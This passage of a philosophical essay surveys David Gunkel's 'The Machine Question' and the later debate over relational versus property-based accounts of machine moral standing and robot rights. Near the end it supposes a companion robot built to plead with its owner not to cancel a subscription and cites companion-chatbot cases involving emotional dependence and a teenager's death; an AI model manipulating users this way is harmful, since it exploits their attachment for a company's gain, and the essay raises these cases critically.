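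Gunkel develops the idea in *The Symptom of Ethics* with a term from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek. A "symptom" in this sense is something that a system has to leave out to hold together. Gunkel argues that the machine is the symptom of ethics, and adds that ethics is rather like a machine. If a machine is a set of instructions that can run in many bodies, then the Ten Commandments, Kant's moral laws and Bentham's "moral arithmetic" all qualify. Gunkel no longer hopes for a theory that leaves nobody out, because he expects every new system to leave something else out. He thinks philosophers should study the exclusions instead.

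The claim is weaker than it sounds because "machine" can mean two things. If the word means whatever people exclude, ethics excludes machines by definition, but we learn nothing about robots. If it means actual devices, the claim is false, since Floridi's ethics includes them. Allen makes a similar complaint when he says that Gunkel really means the idea of a machine, a "will-o'-the-wisp" that can't be pinned down. The historical point about Descartes still holds. People do call a being a "mere machine" to stop a moral question from being asked, without answering it.

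### Living with an open question

Gunkel therefore ends the book without a verdict. In its last sentence, he asks readers to reconsider "without end" what it means to respond (p. 216, quoted by Allen). In the article he draws on Benso, who says that philosophers of the Other must also attend to "the other of the Other" and accept that any account of who the others are will be unjust to somebody.

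People still have to decide how to treat the machines they have. In the book, though not in the article, Gunkel answers with an idea from Descartes, who lived by a provisional morality while he doubted everything else. Gunkel says we can follow moral guidelines as long as we remember that they are provisional (pp. 212–213, according to Coeckelbergh). Coeckelbergh was surprised that Gunkel relied on Descartes after rejecting his view of knowledge throughout. The reviewer at Conscious Entities took the advice to mean living by our society's norms in the meantime, and called it a bit of a "cop-out".

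The advice also works against Gunkel's purpose. Most societies treat machines as tools, so someone who provisionally follows their norms will keep treating machines exactly as Bryson recommends, except with a willingness to reconsider. This has some value, but Gunkel does not say what should change our minds, and he has put in doubt the findings about consciousness or suffering that normally would.

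### Coeckelbergh's objections

Coeckelbergh sympathises with the project, which makes his two main objections to this part of the book more telling.

Coeckelbergh complains that Gunkel suggests throughout that machines can have a face but never explains what this means. Gunkel has rejected criteria, so he can't answer with a list of them. Coeckelbergh asks instead for descriptions of actual or imagined encounters in which a machine confronts somebody as an Other. He also asks what kind of vulnerability machines have, and what violence anyone could do to them. Our concern for animals grew out of knowledge of real violence that hurts them, and Levinas wrote in response to the Second World War. In 2012 most people had no comparable experience of intelligent robots.

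Many people now talk to chatbots every day, so there are plenty of encounters to describe. The question about vulnerability is harder. If a robot's owner keeps a copy of its memory and can replace its body, as Bryson advises, it isn't clear what "Do not kill me" would mean coming from the robot. To answer that, we would have to say what the machine can lose, which is a fact about the machine as well as the encounter.

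Coeckelbergh's other objection is that Gunkel reproduces the human-centred power structure he set out to question. Gunkel criticises human beings for appointing themselves the judges of who counts as a person (p. 66), but near the end of the book he writes that "we, and we alone, are responsible" for setting the boundaries of moral responsibility and for deciding who belongs to this "we" (p. 215). Coeckelbergh adds that we have less control than Gunkel supposes, because language, culture and technology shape how other beings appear to us before we make any decision.

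The passage also fits badly with Levinas, who holds that the demand reaches me whether I like it or not. Gunkel could reply that being responsible for a decision is different from being free to decide as we please. Human beings do draw these boundaries, and blaming their culture for the result would be evasive.

The two philosophers have since become allies, and in their joint 2025 chapter Gunkel and Coeckelbergh still write that moral status depends on how a being stands in relation to us and "how we decide to respond" (p. 287). A few pages later they say that we have been "called upon and obligated" to respond before we know what the other is (p. 294). Together, the two passages suggest that we choose how to respond but not whether we are called to. The chapter also includes Coeckelbergh's point about language and culture. It deals with the part of his objection about control, since no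 reader would think that people assign moral standing at will.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer only part of the objection. They reply at length to other criticisms but not to the part about power. They say that humans "need not be the moral reference point" (p. 290), yet they make moral standing depend on a relation to us. If a company decides that its robots make no demand on anyone, they can say that it has responded badly. To show that it is mistaken, they would need something the decision could get wrong, such as a fact about the robots, but they hold that such facts come after the response.

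## How the book was received and what grew out of it

The Communication Ethics Division of the US National Communication Association named *The Machine Question* the best single-authored book of 2012. Most reviewers also liked it. Blay Whitby, writing in *AISB Quarterly*, which is published by a British society for AI research, praised its clear exposition and called it essential reading for philosophers interested in AI, robot ethics or animal ethics. Jeff Shaw, in the journal *Techné*, recommended it to both general readers and experts as an introduction to robot ethics.

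Allen was more critical. He credited Gunkel with connecting robot ethics to a much broader ethical discussion than earlier writers had, but found the arguments "often hard to discern" and thought the book said too little about actual machines. His example is the dispute over battlefield robots. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed control software that he claimed would make such robots less prone to war crimes than human soldiers. Noel Sharkey thought robots' perception was far too crude to tell combatants from civilians. Gunkel mentions neither, which is a significant gap in a book with a long chapter on moral agency. The gap matters less for Gunkel's main concern, since a robot's skill at recognising civilians has no bearing on whether anyone can wrong the robot.

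Coeckelbergh called the book a "tour de force" that largely succeeds in getting readers to think differently, and he liked its use of both analytic and continental philosophy. But he thought Gunkel, like Levinas, reduced social life to encounters between an "I" and a "you", and so neglected the culture that shapes them.

### From the machine question to the relational approach

On 4 July 2012, just over a week before the book came out, Gunkel, Bryson and Torrance held their symposium in Birmingham under the title "The Machine Question: AI, Ethics and Moral Responsibility". Gunkel and Bryson then edited an issue of the journal Philosophy & Technology based on the papers. The issue contains Gunkel's abridgement of the book and an article by Coeckelbergh on the moral standing of machines.

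According to Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, Gunkel first wrote about the machine question in 2006. Harris thinks Coeckelbergh was the first to call the approach "social-relational", in 2010. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh at first worked largely separately. Gunkel cites Coeckelbergh on only one page of *The Machine Question*, but names him 40 times in *Robot Rights* (2018). Between those books, each reviewed the other's 2012 book. In his review, *Mark Coeckelbergh*, Gunkel (2013) called *Growing Moral Relations* "a real game changer" and regretted only that Levinas was missing from it.

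Harris also searched 270 publications on the moral consideration of artificial entities. Gunkel's name appears in 73 of those he didn't write, or 28.5 percent, slightly more than Nick Bostrom's. This shows how well known Gunkel is in the field, but not how many people agree with him, since many of the mentions may be critical.

*Robot Rights*, which Harris describes as the first book solely on its topic, separates the question of whether robots can have rights from the question of whether they should. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, sets out the four positions that result:

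- Robots cannot have rights and should not have them. This is the instrumental view.
- Robots cannot have rights but should have them. Gunkel puts Kate Darling here, who would protect social robots largely because of what cruelty to them may do to people.
- Robots can have rights but should not have them. This is Bryson's position.
- Robots can have rights and should have them once they have the right properties. Bostrom is one of Gunkel's examples.

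Gunkel rejects the whole table of positions because he doubts that anyone can neatly separate what robots are from how we ought to treat them. In the last chapter he argues for a relational approach instead, as Leonardo's *Review of Robot Rights* reports. Müller replies that problems with the table are no reason to give up the distinction between "is" and "ought". That seems right, since the distinction is much older than the table and doesn't depend on it.

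The third book, *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), is about law as well as morality. Gunkel had already pointed out in *2020*, a piece in The MIT Press Reader, that people who want robots to be legal persons and people who want them to remain property agree that everything must be either a person or property. In the book he tries to deconstruct that pair, as he had earlier tried to do with agent and patient. Both Gunkel and Smith (2023), in *Review of Person, Thing, Robot by David Gunkel*, treat the three books as a trilogy.

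### Reversing the properties approach

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh present the properties approach as an inference in three steps, which Coeckelbergh had set out in 2012:

1. Having property P is sufficient for moral standing.
2. This being has property P.
3. Therefore this being has moral standing.

If P is sentience, for example, the inference shows that any dog that can feel has moral standing. But on its own it can't show that a being lacks that standing. To exclude a machine, a philosopher must also claim that nothing without P has moral standing, which is a stronger claim.

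In his 2013 review, Gunkel rejects the first two steps. He had raised doubts about consciousness and suffering in *The Machine Question*, and in the review he extends them to every property.

The relational approach reverses the order, so that people respond to a being first and find properties in it afterwards. In "Facing Animals" (2014), the two philosophers apply this to farming. Once industrial agriculture has defined animals as raw material for food and clothing, few people see a pig as someone. They therefore propose asking under what conditions an animal can appear to us as a moral subject, instead of what properties it has.

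Gunkel starts from Levinas and the encounter with the Other, while Coeckelbergh pays more attention to how language, culture and technology shape that encounter beforehand. In *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, Lima and colleagues (2021) read Gunkel as giving robots direct moral standing, and Coeckelbergh as giving it to them only indirectly, because human beings value them. If that reading is correct, then on Coeckelbergh's view robots don't have moral standing in Himma's sense, since nobody owes them anything for their own sake.

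### Social construction in 2012 and 2025

In their 2025 chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh call the moral standing of an AI system "a socially constructed recognition" and cite *The Machine Question* as one of the founding works of the relational approach. Yet in that book Gunkel had considered the idea that society constructs agency and patiency and dismissed it as a mere inversion (p. 10, according to Coeckelbergh).

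Part of this conflict is only apparent. In 2012 Gunkel was criticising a view that keeps the categories of agent and patient and merely adds that society assigns them. Elsewhere in the book he writes that moral standing "comes to be conferred and assigned to others" as we interact with them (p. 91, quoted by Coeckelbergh). So the book already contained the relational idea, although Coeckelbergh thought it needed developing. In the 2013 review Gunkel also explains that a theory of social construction could be more than an inversion, but only if it put relations first and treated individuals with rights and responsibilities as taking shape only within them.

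But the 2025 chapter often relies on the simpler idea. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh write that their approach still gives properties a role and "simply inverts the direction of the derivation". By the standard of the 2012 book, that is only the first half of a deconstruction. They also recommend the approach as a framework for practical problems, whereas the book ended with questions that Gunkel said nobody could resolve. He appears to have moved from doubting every account of moral standing to defending one of them. This makes his position more useful, but he now needs to answer his own earlier objection.

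### The charge of relativism

Müller thinks the relational approach amounts to this argument: if I feel responsible for something, it has moral standing; I feel responsible for robots; so robots have moral standing. He then replaces the robots with pencils. He likes nice pencils and expects people to treat his with care, but he thinks it would be close to absurd to conclude that pencils have moral standing.

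Müller doesn't think it helps to add more people or to require them to reflect on their feelings first. A society of pencil-worshippers could ask visitors to respect its customs, but it could not expect them to conclude that pencils really matter morally. Likewise, someone who feels nothing for robots can say that they have no moral standing for him, and a relativist can't tell him he is wrong. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh name Kęstutis Mosakas, who defends the properties approach, as another critic who fears that judgments will be inconsistent without fixed criteria.

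Gunkel could object that this caricatures Levinas, for whom the demand comes from the Other and not from my feelings. Müller's pencil demands nothing from him. But this objection brings back the problem of Simroid's cry, which is how to tell a real demand from one that only feels real.

In the 2025 chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that relativism need not mean that anything goes. They quote the rhetorician Robert Scott, who takes it to mean that people must establish their standards together and keep renewing them. They also appeal to Charles Ess's ethical pluralism, in which cultures share norms but interpret them differently. Coeckelbergh adds that once a community has established a being's moral standing, that standing is a social fact that no individual can change at will. Similarly, a banknote keeps its value even if one shopper thinks it is worthless.

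This answers the case of one man and his pencils, but not that of a society of pencil-worshippers. The low standing of Odysseus's slaves was also a stable social fact. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want to be able to condemn such exclusions, so they need to explain how a whole community can be wrong. Ess's shared norms might provide an explanation. But if a community can violate a norm without realising it, that norm does not depend on how the community happens to relate to its slaves, and the relational approach would then no longer be a complete account of moral standing.

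Müller grants people's attachments some weight, suggesting that they give things a "derived moral status". This would presumably protect a cherished robot for the sake of whoever cherishes it, much as our duty not to smash a neighbour's car is a duty to the neighbour.

### Do the properties come back?

Sætra (2021) argues in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* that the relational approach is indirectly a properties approach, because how we relate to something depends on its properties. People relate differently to a robot that talks than to one that welds car doors. Abootaleb Safdari similarly calls Coeckelbergh's version of the relational approach "superficial" because it risks returning to the properties approach it was meant to replace.

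Sven Nyholm's objection is more careful. He grants that Gunkel is probably right that, psychologically, we don't usually detect a mind in someone first and then work out how to treat them. But he denies that this makes mental properties unimportant to how we should treat them.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer all three critics together. They say they never wanted to discard properties, only to change their role, and that what counts is properties as they appear to us within a relationship. They also reverse Sætra's charge by arguing that the properties approach has always been relational, since its supporters mistake the result of their relationships for the cause.

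That is a reasonable answer to Sætra and Safdari, but it misses Nyholm's point. Suppose a juror decides within minutes that the defendant is guilty and looks for supporting evidence afterwards. The evidence didn't produce his verdict, but it still determines whether the verdict is right. Similarly, people may care about dogs before considering whether dogs feel pain, and the pain can still be what makes it wrong to kick one. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would have to show that properties can't justify a response in order to answer Nyholm, and their account of how responses arise doesn't show this. Their example of farming suggests that properties can justify a response. Many people love dogs and eat pigs, and the natural way to criticise them is to point out how much the two animals have in common.

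Sætra's other main objection is that the approach is still centred on human beings. He distinguishes two kinds of anthropocentrism. In the first, only human beings matter morally, or they matter far more than anything else. In the second, anything might matter, but only because human beings value it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh avoid the first, but Sætra thinks they fall into the second because they make a robot's moral standing depend on how humans relate to it. In their chapter, they address only his point about properties.

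Some critics want the approach to go further. Puzio (2024), in *Not relational enough*, would also rethink properties such as consciousness and intelligence. Philosophers usually define these with humans in mind, but Puzio would tie them to particular bodies, actions and surroundings.

### Machines made to be cared about

In *A Friendly Critique of Levinasian Machine Ethics* (2022), Patrick Gamez is sympathetic to Gunkel's aim of putting moral demands before theories of what things are, but he thinks Gunkel carries it out in the wrong way. He argues that the theory would have to be more faithful to Levinas to succeed, and that it would then have undesirable consequences in an economy where companies profit from digital surveillance. He prefers an ethics of design that changes the forms of moral life people share.

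A company could build a companion robot that pleads with its owner not to cancel the subscription. This should worry a follower of Levinas, because if a demand binds us before we may ask what lies behind it, the company can create obligations to its own products.

Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) are far more critical in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, arguing that machines are not the kind of thing to which anyone could grant or deny rights. They also think ethicists should be discussing limits on machines, because machines already harm the most marginalised people. Legally, they argue, robot rights would resemble corporate rights more than human rights, and corporate rights have mostly weakened workers, consumers and voters. They call talk of robot rights a "smoke screen" that could shield the makers of today's AI from legal accountability.

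Two of these writers, Birhane and van Dijk, had earlier described Gunkel's motives more generously. Their *Robot Rights?* (2020) placed him in a "critical, emancipatory strand" of robot ethics, whose supporters hope that discussing robots will expose the oppressive foundations of Western ethics and so help women and people of colour. The later objection is about consequences, so good intentions don't answer it.

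Still, the danger to accountability depends on which rights a legislature grants. The law protects dogs from cruelty and also makes their owners pay for bites, so protecting a robot need not excuse its manufacturer. Allowing a robot to own property or bear liability would be more dangerous, because a company could use the robot to absorb claims against itself. The relational approach also seems easier for companies to exploit than the properties approach. A sentience test would require a company to show that its product can feel, whereas if standing comes from the role a machine plays in people's lives, the company only has to make its machines lovable and sell many of them.

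In the 2025 chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh do not reply to Gamez or to Birhane and her co-authors. They say their approach helps people question "technocratic power structures", but a reply would have to explain what happens when technology companies design the relationships.

### Recent work on AI systems

Philosophers still disagree about both approaches. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026), a book chapter, rejects the social-relational approach and defends a properties approach based on rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness. Some of these properties are easier to test for in a machine than sentience is, which partly avoids the problem of other minds. It is less clear that they are enough for moral standing, since a highly intelligent system that felt nothing might have no interests to protect.

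Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, agree with Gunkel. They present the machine question as the successor to the animal question and credit him with showing that the properties approach fails and needs a relational replacement. This fits his later books better than the 2012 one, which did not offer a replacement. Their own replacement, a framework called RELATE, sorts interactions between people and AI into four tiers. They want companies to carry out "relational impact assessments", and they include a sample assessment of a companion chatbot. They say they are not claiming that current AI systems are conscious.

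Their cases include Replika, a companion app that Italian regulators banned in 2023 after users reported emotional dependence and grief, and a family's 2024 lawsuit against Character.ai after the death of a fourteen-year-old who had talked to its chatbots at length. These cases are strong reasons to regulate companion AI, but the people who suffered were users and their families, so the cases support duties to human beings. Bryson could therefore accept an impact assessment without granting the chatbot any standing.

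Pasandi and Pasandi also cite an experiment by Ladak and colleagues (2024) with 1,163 participants. People were more inclined to give an AI moral consideration if it had a physical body, behaved helpfully towards others, made its own decisions or expressed emotion. Pasandi and Pasandi take this as support for their framework, because people were responding to social cues and not to proof of consciousness. The result fits Sætra's objection at least as well, since all four are features of the AI. An experiment of this kind can only show what makes people care about a machine, not whether they owe it anything.
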